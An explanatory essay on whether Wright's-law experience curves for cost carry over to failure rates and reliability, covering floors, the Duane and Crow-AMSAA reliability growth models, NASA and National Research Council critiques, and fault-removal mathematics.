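# Do Experience Curves for Cost Carry Over to Capability and Reliability?

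## Wright's law and measures that have a limit

Wright's law is the rule that the cost of making one unit of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists and engineers also call it the experience curve or the learning curve. It is named after Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, who published the pattern for airplanes in 1936. Later studies fitted it to ships, machine tools, chemicals, semiconductors and solar panels, and planners use it to forecast a technology's future cost as total production grows.

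Machines and people also tend to fail less often with practice, but it is far from clear that failures, defects and accidents should follow the same curve as cost. Cost can keep falling towards zero indefinitely, whereas the usual measure of reliability, the share of attempts that succeed, cannot rise above 100%.

### The formula, and what Wright measured

Write x for cumulative experience, the running total of units made (or, in other settings, hours tested, miles driven or operations done). The law says that unit cost is

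C(x) = a·x^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and the exponent b sets how steep the decline is. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, meaning the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. Industry calls this an 80% curve, because each doubling leaves 80% of the cost. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, spelled it out for aircraft: the eighth plane takes only 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth only 80% as much as the fiftieth. On ordinary axes the curve drops fast and then trails off. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −b, which is very convenient for anyone who wants to extend it with a ruler.

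Wright had less evidence for the law than its later reputation suggests. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of Wright's data series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40. The horizontal axis showed each plane's sequence number, and Mishina thinks Wright may not have cared much whether that number stood for accumulated output or for the rate of output. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis, adds that Wright began these studies in 1922, assumed no major design changes during production, and found that the total cost curve was a series of straight segments, with the slope changing at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve, and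 that only one of Wright's three explanations clearly involves learning. The others include spreading machine setup time over more planes.

Wright's vertical axis showed the cumulative average of labour hours, which is all the hours spent so far divided by all the planes built so far. J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, later restated the rule for the hours that each successive plane took. If those hours follow a power law with b = 0.32, then over a long run the cumulative average is nearly 50% higher than the figure for the latest plane. Likewise, dividing total failures by total miles makes an improving system look less reliable than the version now on the road.

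Mishina's own case is an example of a good cost record. Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle spent an average of 142,837 direct labour hours on each of the five B-17 bombers it delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 hours on each one in August 1944. A standard regression on the monthly figures gives an exponent of 0.472, which means that hours per plane fall by 27.9% each time cumulative output doubles. Mishina is cautious about that estimate because the errors in neighbouring months are correlated. By December 1944, with the plant cutting back, the hours had risen again to 21,357 per plane. A pure experience curve cannot produce such a rise, because cumulative output never falls.

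### Turning success into failure

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task half the time after 100 attempts, and its success rate is multiplied by 1.1 with each doubling of attempts. The formula gives a success rate of 97% after seven doublings and an impossible 107% after eight. A smaller exponent only delays this, because any rising power law eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

The remedy is to count failures. Where each attempt either succeeds or fails, the failure rate f is one minus the success rate, and

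f(x) = a·x^(−b)

can fall for ever without touching zero. Success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% become failure rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis.

The formula can still put the failure rate above 100% when x is small. The odds of failure, f/(1 − f), avoid this problem because they count failures per success and have no upper limit. The odds are 1 at a failure rate of 50%, 0.111 at 10%, and 0.0101 at 1%, where they barely differ from the failure rate itself. The choice between the two measures therefore matters for early systems that fail often, but makes little difference for mature ones.

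For anything that runs continuously, the natural measure is mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. It is the reciprocal of the failure rate per hour, so if the failure rate falls as x^(−b), mean time between failures rises as x^b and has no upper limit. It suits the study of reliability growth, the engineering term for a failure rate that falls as testers find and repair faults.

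This is only a change of units. It removes an arithmetical reason why reliability could not follow Wright's law, but gives no reason to think that reliability does follow it.

### What a tenfold improvement costs

If failures follow a power law, cutting the failure rate tenfold requires experience to grow by a factor m such that m^(−b) = 1/10, which means m = 10^(1/b).

| Exponent b | Learning rate | Experience needed for a tenfold cut | Experience needed for a hundredfold cut |
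| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 19% | about 2,150 times | about 4.6 million times |
| 0.6 | 34% | about 46 times | about 2,150 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 100 times |

The answer depends heavily on b. A fleet that doubled its total mileage every year would need about eleven years for a tenfold cut with an exponent of 0.3 and five and a half with an exponent of 0.6, though either would look like healthy progress on a chart.

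If the failure rate follows Wright's law, the multiple of experience needed to cut it by a given factor doesn't depend on the starting rate. Going from 90% success to 99% therefore takes the same multiple as going from 99% to 99.9%. (If the odds of failure follow the law instead, the first step takes a slightly larger multiple, because it cuts the odds elevenfold rather than about tenfold.) But the second step takes many more trials. With b = 0.6, a system that reaches 90% after 1,000 trials reaches 99% at about 46,000 and 99.9% at about 2.2 million.

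VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." The Technium, a blog by the writer Kevin Kelly, records the same idea as workplace folklore, in which going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much time and money as the previous nine. Taken literally, this describes an exponential curve, where failures fall by a fixed percentage for each added unit of effort. That is much more optimistic than a power law, where they fall by a fixed percentage for each doubling of experience. Both can be true if "work" and "experience" are different things. An engineering team of constant size may add a nine every two years while the mileage of the fleet it learns from grows 46-fold over the same period. If the fleet stops growing, the team may find that the next nine takes more work than the last.

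### Floors

A power law that runs to zero assumes that experience can eventually remove every cause of failure. Often some causes are out of its reach. The simplest repair is to add a constant c, the floor, which is the failure rate that remains however much experience of the same kind accumulates:

f(x) = c + a·x^(−b)

Take a floor of 1%, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so that f = 0.01 + 0.5x^(−0.5).

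| Attempts x | Failure rate with the floor | Failure rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.05% | 0.05% |

After 10,000 attempts, the pure power law predicts one failure in 200 attempts, but the true rate is one in 67. After a million attempts, the predicted failure rate is too low by a factor of 21.

The floor is hard to see in early data. A line drawn between the first attempt and the hundredth has a slope of 0.46, close enough to the underlying 0.5 that a few noisy points would hide the difference. Extended to 10,000 attempts, that line gives 0.7%, less than half the true rate, and at a million it gives 0.08%, about a thirteenth of the true rate. The bend shows only once the falling part of the curve has shrunk to about the size of the floor, which happens at 2,500 attempts in this example. Targets close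 to the floor also take many more attempts to reach. The system reaches 2% at 2,500 attempts and 1.1% at 250,000, but it never reaches 1%.

Cost curves can have floors too, and early researchers on aircraft costs argued about them at length. According to Colasuonno's review, P. Guibert and a Boeing study both concluded that the cost curve approaches a horizontal line, and G. W. Carr expected a flat stretch with negligible further improvement. Armen Alchian, at the RAND Corporation, found no sign that the decline stopped, but allowed that much larger production runs might show otherwise. Harold Asher, also at RAND, seems to have made the most useful point. If a total cost is a sum of parts, it can follow a straight line on logarithmic axes only if every part has the same slope, which is usually not the case. W. Z. Hirsch found that machining work followed an 87.1% curve on average and assembly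 work a 75.4% curve. As output grows, the slowly improving part makes up more of the total, and the combined curve flattens towards it. A floor is the extreme case, in which one part has a slope of zero. The same argument applies to failures, since a failure rate is also a sum over causes, and experience reduces failures from some causes faster than from others.

Fuel and materials are the obvious sources of a cost floor. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the cost of American coal power between 1882 and 2006 into its components. The cost of building plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. The price of coal fluctuated with no overall trend. They argue that even if construction costs began falling steadily again, the price of coal would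 put a fluctuating floor under the total cost.

Their record also includes a performance measure with a limit, thermal efficiency, which behaves much as a success rate might. It is the share of the coal's energy that leaves the plant as electricity. The earliest plants managed less than 3%. Average efficiency grew more than tenfold over the first eighty years, then stayed at about 32–34% for the next fifty. Thermodynamics limits typical current designs to around 46%, and losses in boilers, turbines and generators reduce that further. Efficiency levelled off well below the theoretical limit because closing the remaining gap would have cost more in construction than it saved in fuel. A failure rate could stall for the same economic reason, at a level where further improvement is possible but not considered worth the cost.

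### Experience or time?

A straight line on logarithmic axes doesn't show that experience caused the improvement. The technology researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the line can appear by arithmetic alone, a result that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extend to noisy data. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially, x = x₀·e^(gt), and failures (or costs) fall exponentially with time for some unrelated reason, f = f₀·e^(−kt). Solve the first equation for t and put the result into the second:

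f = f₀·(x/x₀)^(−k/g)

This is Wright's law with b = k/g, and experience did nothing to produce it.

The exponent in this case depends as much on how fast output grew as on how fast the technology improved. Suppose failures fall by 20% a year whatever anyone does. The data will show a learning rate of 20% if mileage doubles every year, but 36% if it doubles every two years. An exponent measured on a fast-growing fleet may therefore not hold if the fleet's growth rate changes.

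Falling costs can also cause output to grow, rather than the reverse. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, imagines a solar industry in which costs fall 20% every two years for outside reasons and each price cut doubles demand. Cumulative output then doubles every two years too, and the chart shows a perfect 20% learning curve, although making more panels has no effect on cost. The same confusion can arise with reliability, since fewer failures lead operators to put more vehicles on the road and bring surgeons more patients.

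Lafond and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters for forecasting, using cost data for 51 products and technologies. One model tied cost to cumulative production, which they assumed the forecaster knew in advance. The other was a plain exponential trend in time, which they call Moore's law after the trend in computer chips. They fitted each model to six-year windows and used it to predict later costs that they already knew. The two did about equally well because, as they show algebraically, the experience model can beat the time trend only if production grows erratically, and for most products cumulative production follows a smooth exponential. Experience is also hard to separate from scale. Mishina observes that monthly output usually rises along with cumulative output, so when a factory's costs fall, the cause may be its larger scale more than its accumulated experience.

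The best evidence for separating the effect of experience from that of time comes from the Second World War, when military need drove production up and down with little regard to price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American wartime records to separate the two. According to *What's New Under the Sun*, they found that experience accounted for 67% of the fall in labour hours across 152 kinds of vehicle, mostly aircraft, 40% of the fall in unit cost across 523 products, and 46% of the fall in an index of contract prices. Experience did matter, but less than the headline curve suggested. Under a power law, if the curve has an exponent of 0.6 and only half of that is due to experience, a tenfold cut through experience alone requires 2,150 times as much experience, rather than 46 times.

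Records of technical performance, as opposed to cost, give further support to time trends. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, review long records for about 30 technologies whose performance improved by a roughly constant percentage per year. They then use patent citation patterns to estimate rates for 1,757 technology domains, ranging from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a class of network software. Few of these domains have direct performance records, so most of the rates are statistical inferences. The paper also cites earlier work in which performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents, a rough proxy for effort, did not grow exponentially. That is hard to reconcile with a pure experience curve. But steady exponential growth is possible only for measures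 that are far from any upper limit, such as calculations per second. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it has to be converted to a different measure before it can be compared with these.

### Robots, and learners that get smarter

The question has become more pressing because some forecasts of economic growth depend on experience curves for robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider an economy in which robots build more robots. The robot population grows at a constant rate if the technology stands still, and the growth rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make. The speed-up depends on how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost, which is 1/b. Davidson and Hadshar say they have no reliable figure for robots, so they borrow from other sectors: 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, about 3 for the economy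 as a whole, and 0.2 for Moore's law, a famous outlier. They settle on 1 to 5 doublings, which means an exponent between 0.2 and 1. That range is usable for costs, but if failures had the same range of exponents, cutting them tenfold would take between 10 and 100,000 times the experience.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses 2017 data on what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The calculation leaves out the experience curve and any other efficiencies from greater volume. It still depends on reliability, because it assumes full automation. Binder argues that if people must still handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. If the share of work that needs a person falls as x^(−b) while yearly output grows in proportion to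 x, the total demand for human help changes as x^(1−b). That demand stays constant at b = 1, but at b = 0.3 a thousandfold expansion needs about 126 times as many people on hand, which brings back the labour shortage that automation was supposed to end.

Most experience curves come from human workers and engineers, and forecasters disagree about what would happen if much more capable AI systems took over the learning. Perhaps a smarter learner learns more from each unit, say ten times as much. Replacing x by 10x in the formula multiplies the result by 10^(−b), which halves it at b = 0.3 and quarters it at b = 0.6. The curve drops once and then continues with its old slope, so AI-run factories would reach with 10 billion robots the performance that human-run ones would have reached with 100 billion. The size of the drop depends on whether the AI can also reinterpret old records. By the time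 cumulative production has doubled, its effective experience is 20 times what the human learners had at the handover if it can, and 11 times if it learns only from new units.

Cost analysts encountered a weaker form of head start long ago. Colasuonno describes a Stanford Research Institute formula that adds a fixed number of units to x to represent know-how from earlier products. Unlike the effect of a multiplier, the effect of this addition fades as production grows.

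Others expect intelligence to steepen the curve. The objection is that a steeper slope implies an ever-widening gap in what the two learners get from each unit, and this growing advantage needs an explanation. With a = 1 in both cases, a learner with b = 0.6 does as well after 1,000 units as a learner with b = 0.3 does after a million, and as well after 10,000 as the other does after 100 million. One possible explanation is that understanding can replace trial and error altogether. Engineers who know the loads and the strength of the rope can build a footbridge that holds on the first try, where a community without that knowledge might have lost hundreds of bridges before reaching the same design. But this could still be a single very large shift rather than a permanently steeper slope.

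It is also possible that the main difference is where each learner gets stuck. A factory run by ten-year-olds would probably stop improving early, perhaps before it made a working robot, rather than follow the adult curve with a delay. In the formula, the more capable learner would have a lower c.

In reliability data, a lower floor is easy to mistake for a steeper slope. Suppose two learners both have a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, but one has a floor of 1% and the other a floor of 0.1%. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the first learner's failure rate falls from 6.0% to 1.5%, and the second's from 5.1% to 0.6%. Straight lines fitted to those figures on log-log axes give exponents of 0.30 and 0.46, so the second learner appears to learn faster. Both learn at the same rate, but by 10,000 attempts most of the first learner's remaining failures come from its floor, which more practice can't reduce.

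## Prototypes that are tested and repaired

Engineers first applied the learning curve to failures in the development of aircraft equipment. Hoping for reliability growth, a development team runs a prototype until it fails, finds the cause, changes the design and tests the machine again. Cumulative experience here means the total operating hours of all the prototypes on test.

### Duane's rule

The rule came from General Electric, where Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, compared the development records of several complex machines. According to SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British handbook, the five data sets included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. For each, Duane divided the failures so far by the test hours so far and plotted the result against the hours on log-log paper. The points fell close to straight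 lines with similar slopes. Duane proposed using these lines to monitor development, predict its progress and plan test programmes.

If N(t) is the number of failures in the first t hours, the rule for the cumulative failure rate is

N(t)/t = a·t^(−b)

This is Wright's law with test hours in place of airplanes and failures in place of labour. Multiplying by t gives N(t) = a·t^(1−b), and the slope of that curve is the current failure rate:

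r(t) = (1 − b)·a·t^(−b)

Like Wright's cumulative average of labour hours, the cumulative mean time between failures lags behind the current value because it includes the early results. The current value is the cumulative one divided by 1 − b. With b = 0.4, a machine that has averaged 100 hours between failures over the whole test should now be averaging 167.

*Duane plots*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that virtually all reliability improvement tests have exponents between 0.3, for a minimally effective programme, and 0.6, close to the best that anyone achieves. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 2,150 times as many test hours at an exponent of 0.3 and about 46 times as many at 0.6. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* lists exponents of 0.35 for a jet engine with an afterburner, 0.38 for an aircraft generator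 and 0.60 for a complex hydromechanical system.

A small difference in the exponent b can greatly change the length and cost of a test. In an example from SaRS, a prototype has averaged 60 hours between failures over its first 100 hours of testing, and the target is 600. Reaching the target takes about 9,000 test hours if b is 0.40 but only 7,600 if b is 0.41, and no one can know b that precisely in advance.

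The exponent also depends on how harshly the team treats the prototype. In *Reliability Growth Prediction*, a study for the US Air Force, Oates, Gibson and McLain (1986) examined 30 items of aircraft electronics. Exponents averaged about 0.5 in tests designed to provoke failures and 0.35 in tests that simulated ordinary missions. They guessed that gentle operation would give about 0.2. An hour on a vibrating table at 71°C evidently counts for more than an hour of quiet running, so hours are not a uniform measure of experience.

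### Crow's model, and a fit by hand

A line drawn through points on log-log paper doesn't show how much of the pattern is due to chance. In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned Duane's rule into a statistical model that could be used to estimate this. The Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at random around some average rate. The rate is constant between design changes, and each successful repair lowers it by a step. Crow approximated these steps with the smooth curve r(t) above. The number of failures by time t then varies by chance around an average of a·t^(1−b).

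Statisticians call such a process nonhomogeneous because its rate changes with time. An exponent of zero means no growth, and a negative exponent means the machine is getting worse. The main American handbook, the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), applies the model only within a single phase of testing and advises users to check that it fits before relying on it. Analysts have since applied the model well beyond military hardware, including to self-driving test cars.

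Fitting the model takes only a pocket calculator. NIST gives the example of a 1,500-hour test with eight failures.

| Failure | Hours on test, t | ln(1500/t) | Cumulative mean time between failures (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33 | 3.82 | 33 |
| 2 | 76 | 2.98 | 38 |
| 3 | 145 | 2.34 | 48 |
| 4 | 347 | 1.46 | 87 |
| 5 | 555 | 0.99 | 111 |
| 6 | 811 | 0.61 | 135 |
| 7 | 1,212 | 0.21 | 173 |
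| 8 | 1,499 | 0.00 | 187 |

The method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed failure times most probable. For n failures in a test of T hours, with a small correction for bias, the formula in NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* is

1 − b = (n − 1) / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

The logarithms add up to 12.42, so 1 − b = 7/12.42 = 0.563 and b = 0.437, a learning rate of 26%. The logarithms average 1.55, compared with about 1 for a steady failure rate, because the failures bunch towards the start. The cumulative mean time between failures at the end of the test is 1,500/8 = 187.5 hours, and dividing this by 0.563 gives a current figure of 333 hours.

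This looks like a healthy result in the middle of NIST's range, but eight failures are too few for a precise estimate. Without the bias correction, the current figure is 291 hours, and the standard tables that SaRS reproduces give a 90% confidence interval of roughly 130 to 870 hours. The improvement itself is also uncertain, because a machine with a constant failure rate would produce a list at least this front-loaded about 7% of the time.

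### The trap in cumulative plots

Suppose a prototype fails five times in its first ten hours and then never fails again. Its cumulative failure rate, N/t, is 5/10 after ten hours, 5/100 after a hundred and 5/1,000 after a thousand. On a log-log plot these points form a straight line with an exponent of 1, far better than NIST's best programmes, even though the prototype has not improved since the tenth hour. The rate falls only because t keeps growing while N stays at five.

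The cumulative average can still suggest improvement that isn't happening if failures continue at a steady rate. Oates and colleagues imagine a system that fails five times in the first 100 hours and once every 100 hours after that. Its true mean time between failures is a constant 100 hours from then on, but the cumulative figure rises from 20 hours to 33, 43, 50 and eventually 71 at the thousandth hour, as the early failures count for less in the average. Oates and colleagues give the slope as 0.43, and a least-squares line through their ten points gives 0.54. Either slope would look normal for a well-run growth programme. With a slope of 0.54, Duane's formula would also put the current mean time between failures at 155 hours, compared with the true 100.

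Their real data had the same weakness. Duane's line passed close to the cumulative points for most of the equipment. Where it fitted significantly, its average error for the cumulative mean time between failures was 8% to 25%. When they compared the fitted curve with the failures in separate stretches of the test, the average error was 29% to 94%. A cumulative average changes slowly, so almost any smooth curve will follow it. This may be why an earlier Hughes Aircraft study, which they cite, found that Duane's model was seldom the best fit but almost always acceptable.

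They also looked for what made some exponents higher than others. No combination of equipment characteristics and programme features they tried explained more than half of the variation, but the time of the first failure and the total length of the test together explained 87%. A prototype that happened to fail in its first few hours thus appeared to improve quickly over the rest of the test, only because its curve started from that early failure.

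For one unit, an interface to an aircraft's radars, the cumulative mean time between failures rose from 5 hours to 167 over about 2,500 hours of testing. The unit became more reliable mainly because one design defect, which had caused the first seven of its fifteen failures, disappeared within the first tenth of the test. On a chart, though, the rise looks like long, steady progress.

Counting failures in separate, equal blocks of time can show whether a machine is still improving. If it is, later blocks should contain fewer failures than earlier ones.

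### NASA's re-analysis

Harry Jones, a systems engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, has argued that most reliability growth is of this brief kind. Jones (2022), in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, begins with a list of 56 failures that Crow had used to illustrate the growth model. A line fitted to the cumulative plot gives

N(t)/t = 0.640·t^(−0.283)

or a learning rate of about 18%. Jones prefers a description in which the cumulative rate follows a·t^(−b) + c while the team is repairing faults, and then stays constant at c + d. The constant c is a floor, made up of failures that nobody can correct. The constant d comes from faults that the team could have corrected but didn't.

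The Department of Defense handbook lists all 56 failure times from a 400-hour test, so they are easy to count in blocks.

| Test hours | Failures observed | Failures implied by the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–100 | 14 | 17 |
| 100–200 | 15 | 11 |
| 200–300 | 10 | 10 |
| 300–400 | 17 | 9 |

The last block was the worst, although the curve implies that failures should have fallen by almost half between the first block and the last. The exponent of 0.283 comes from a few failures in the opening hours, which dominate the left side of a logarithmic plot. The Department of Defense reports that maximum likelihood gives only 0.073. The handbook describes even this as statistically significant, which is doubtful. By the chi-squared test that the handbook applies elsewhere to the same list, a machine with a constant failure rate would show at least as strong a trend about one time in four.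 Without the single failure at 0.7 hours, the estimated growth disappears.

So Jones is right that a constant rate describes most of this test. It may describe all of it, with no growth phase.

The rate did not fall because most of the failures came from faults that the team did not repair during the test. Testing revealed faults, but the machine could improve only when the team fixed them. Only 14 of the 56 failures came from faults repaired during the test. Another 32 came from 16 faults whose repair the team put off until the end, and some of those recurred three or four times in the meantime. The remaining ten were of types that it had no plans to fix. In Jones's terms, much of the constant rate was d rather than c. The Department of Defense estimates that the delayed repairs would raise the mean time between failures from 7.7 hours to 10.8 at once, without further testing.

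Jones, in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, extends the argument to 14 data sets, 13 of them from military handbooks. For each, Jones uses the final cumulative failure rate as an estimate of the constant rate, subtracts it, and fits a power law to the remainder.

| Result | Data sets |
| --- | --- |
| Early excess of failures shrinking roughly as 1/t (exponents 0.93 to 1.18), then a substantial constant rate | 9 |
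| Slower decline (exponent 0.49) | 1 |
| No growth; the final rate was two to five times the initial one | 4 |

In the ten sets with growth, the final cumulative rate averaged 17% of the initial rate and ranged from 2.4% to 53%. The growth phase typically lasted about six failures and took up between a quarter and a half of the test.

Once the early faults stop causing failures, their contribution to the cumulative rate is a fixed number divided by t, which produces an exponent near 1. The exponents near 1 therefore suggest that the early excess of failures ended. They do not mean that failures halved with each doubling of experience, and they do not measure how fast the engineers learned. The exponent also depends heavily on the constant that Jones subtracts. For the first five failures on Crow's list, it is 0.55 with nothing subtracted, 0.84 with 0.16 failures an hour subtracted, and 1.23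 with 0.22.

Ten of the 14 data sets showed growth, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Jones's initial rate is one divided by the time to the first failure. The first failure of a machine with a constant rate comes sooner than average 63% of the time, so chance alone would make about nine of the 14 sets appear to improve. The size of the falls is more persuasive. In eight sets the final rate was less than a fifth of the initial one, and chance would produce two or three such cases. Some of these machines probably did improve and then stopped improving. As for the four sets that got worse, Jones points out that nobody should expect growth from a test that only measures the failure rate.

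Jones was not the first to put a floor under the curve. Oates and colleagues preferred a model from IBM in which the current failure rate is

r(t) = c + k·e^(−qt)

Here c is the rate of random failures, which testing cannot reduce, and k is the initial rate of failures from correctable defects. These defects disappear exponentially rather than following a power law. The Hughes study found that this model fitted airborne equipment best. Oates and colleagues tried it on only two of their own data sets, with reasonable results, so there is little evidence for preferring an exponential to a power law. Stronger evidence supports the constant term c. In six of their programmes, failures that the manufacturers classed as random occurred at 5 to 8 times the rate predicted from the parts list, a fairly consistent ratio given that the tests were deliberately harsh.

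### Better machines without better designs

Even where failures became rarer, the designers may have learned little. In the programmes that Oates and colleagues surveyed, engineers were under pressure to finish within six months to a year. When a unit failed, technicians replaced the broken part and restarted the test while others looked for the cause. The curves showed reliability growth even though design changes reached the test units only towards the end, if at all, and many had to wait for production.

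The likely explanation is burn-in. B. H. Swett, quoted by Oates and colleagues, told a 1978 seminar on reliability growth, "The weakest part of the test article fails first." Its replacement comes at random from the spares store and is almost certainly better. After enough replacements, the machine has lost its weak parts and runs well. But the next machine off the production line will have its own weak parts, because nobody has changed the design.

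In a factory, by contrast, the hundredth airplane is cheaper than the tenth because workers and managers carry knowledge from one to the next. Burn-in produces a similar-looking curve without that transfer. An analyst cannot distinguish the two from failure times alone, and also needs to know the cause of each failure, what the engineers changed and when. Oates and colleagues wanted future programmes to collect this information. They also recommended a separate test after all the repairs, under realistic conditions and with the design frozen, to see whether the improvement was real.

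### Projecting beyond the test

A panel of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed these models for the Pentagon in *Reliability Growth* (2015) and judged each of their three uses separately. It thought them reasonable for budgeting test hours before development begins, when little else is known, provided that planners take the exponent from similar systems. It also accepted them for tracking reliability during a test, if someone checks the assumptions, though it suspected that in many cases they amounted to no more than ordinary curve fitting.

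The panel was much harsher about forecasting. It "does not support the use of these models for such predictions" without comprehensive validation, and added that validation would probably show repeatedly that the models cannot predict reliability beyond the very near future.

One of its reasons is that the smooth curve shows a prototype's reliability rising hour by hour during the test, even if nobody changes the design, whereas real improvement comes in steps, when engineers install repairs. A more serious problem is that hours on test are often a poor measure of what the test has covered. If a team fixes the faults that appear in the cold and then moves the prototype to a hot chamber, the failure rate may go up even though the machine has fewer faults than before. Similarly, a sound programme can appear to be going backwards when realistic tests follow gentle laboratory ones. The panel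 mentions the idea of a separate growth curve for each environment, which it considers somewhat extreme, but it is hard to dispute that a failure rate depends on both the machine and its conditions of use.

Defenders of the models do not dispute most of this. SaRS acknowledges that Duane's formula gives an infinite failure rate at time zero and predicts endless growth. But it argues that early data are too scattered for the infinite rate to matter, and that the curve often shows no levelling off for several thousand hours, if it levels off at all. In its view, engineers can use the formula as long as it fits the data over the range that matters in development. SaRS even regards forecasting as the main value of a growth model. Despite their criticisms, Oates and colleagues also thought Duane's model useful for predicting later growth once a test had produced enough data to fix its parameters.

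This is a fair defence of short projections from a programme that carries on as before, but not of long ones. In NIST's eight-failure example, raising the mean time between failures tenfold from 333 hours would take about 290,000 hours of testing at the fitted exponent, or 33 years of continuous running for one prototype. Several thousand hours without a visible floor provide very little evidence about a forecast on that scale.

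If a tracking model fits badly because repairs came in batches, analysts should not extrapolate from it, according to CSIAC (2013), an American defence information centre. They can instead use projection models, which estimate how much reliability will improve once particular repairs are in place. The Department of Defense revalidated its handbook in April 2016, after the panel's criticisms, and still lists both kinds of model.

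For planning, the US Army moved away from Duane's endless line even before the panel reported. A 2011 memorandum told its programme managers to use a curve with an explicit limit. The limit depends on the share of the initial failure rate that the team intends to address, s, and the average fraction of each fault's failure rate that a repair removes, d. The failure rate can then never fall below

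c = (1 − s·d) × initial failure rate

In the handbook's example, a prototype starts with 25 hours between failures, the team plans to address 95% of the failure rate, and repairs are 80% effective. At least 24% of the initial failure rate therefore remains, which limits the mean time between failures to about 104 hours. Under Duane's rule with b = 0.4, testing for 316 times as long would give a tenfold improvement. The Army's formula limits the improvement to 4.2-fold, however long the test, unless the team addresses more of the faults or repairs them better.

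The values of s and d depend partly on judgement. Experts supply the effectiveness figures, and the National Research Council's panel warned that this subjectivity limits how far anyone should trust a projection based on them, especially when a programme is well short of its target. Slightly optimistic figures can inflate the projection considerably. If repairs in the same example were 90% effective instead of 80%, the limit would rise from 104 hours to 172.

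## How removing faults one by one can give a power law

Duane's rule summarises test records but does not explain them. One possible explanation is that a new machine or program contains many faults, some of which cause failures far more often than others. The frequent ones show up first, so engineers repair them first. The rarer faults that remain take longer to find, so progress slows even if every repair succeeds.

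### From single faults to a curve

Suppose a system starts with N faults, and fault i causes failures at random, at an average rate of λᵢ per hour. The first time it does so, engineers repair it for good. The chance that the fault is still there after t hours is e^(−λᵢt), and as long as it is there it adds λᵢ to the failure rate. Adding up all the faults gives the expected failure rate, meaning the average over many such systems:

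r(t) = Σ λᵢ·e^(−λᵢt)

Each term in this sum is an exponential curve, but their total can have a quite different shape. For example, a system might have ten common faults that each cause a failure every 100 hours on average, ten occasional faults that each do so every 1,000 hours, and ten rare faults that each do so every 10,000 hours. The table gives the expected failures per 1,000 hours.

| Hours of testing so far | Common faults | Occasional faults | Rare faults | All faults |
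| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 111 |
| 100 | 37 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 3.7 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Between 100 and 10,000 hours, the total failure rate falls by a factor of 127, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.05. The common faults cause most failures at first, then the occasional ones, then the rare ones, and this succession produces a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The line ends after 10,000 hours because no rarer group is left to take over, and the failure rate then drops steeply.

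If all 30 faults had the same rate, there would be no handovers. The failure rate would fall along a single exponential curve, from the same initial total of 111 failures per 1,000 hours to 2.7 after 1,000 hours and practically zero after 10,000.

### What the spread of rates implies

With many faults, it is easier to describe how densely they are spread over the possible rates. Let ρ(λ) be the number of faults per unit of rate near λ. The sum then becomes an integral:

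r(t) = ∫ λ·ρ(λ)·e^(−λt) dλ

If ρ(λ) = k·λ^(b−2), where k is a constant, the integral works out as

r(t) = k·Γ(b)·t^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b and equals 1 when b = 1. This is a power law whose exponent depends only on how the faults are spread.

The simplest case is b = 1. The density is then k/λ, so every tenfold band of rates contains the same number of faults, and the failure rate is k/t. The example has ten faults per band, so k is about 4.3. After 1,000 hours, the formula gives 4.3 failures per 1,000 hours, close to the 4.6 in the table.

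For an exponent below 1, each tenfold band of failure rates must hold 10^(1−b) times as many faults as the band above it, or about four times as many at b = 0.4. The expected total number of failures then grows as t^(1−b), without limit. (At b = 1 it also grows without limit, but only by a fixed number of failures for each tenfold increase in testing.) But if engineers repair each fault at its first failure, N faults can cause at most N failures. If the number of faults is finite, a curve with an exponent below 1 must therefore eventually steepen. Duane's exponents of 0.3 to 0.6 can fit this account only over a limited range.

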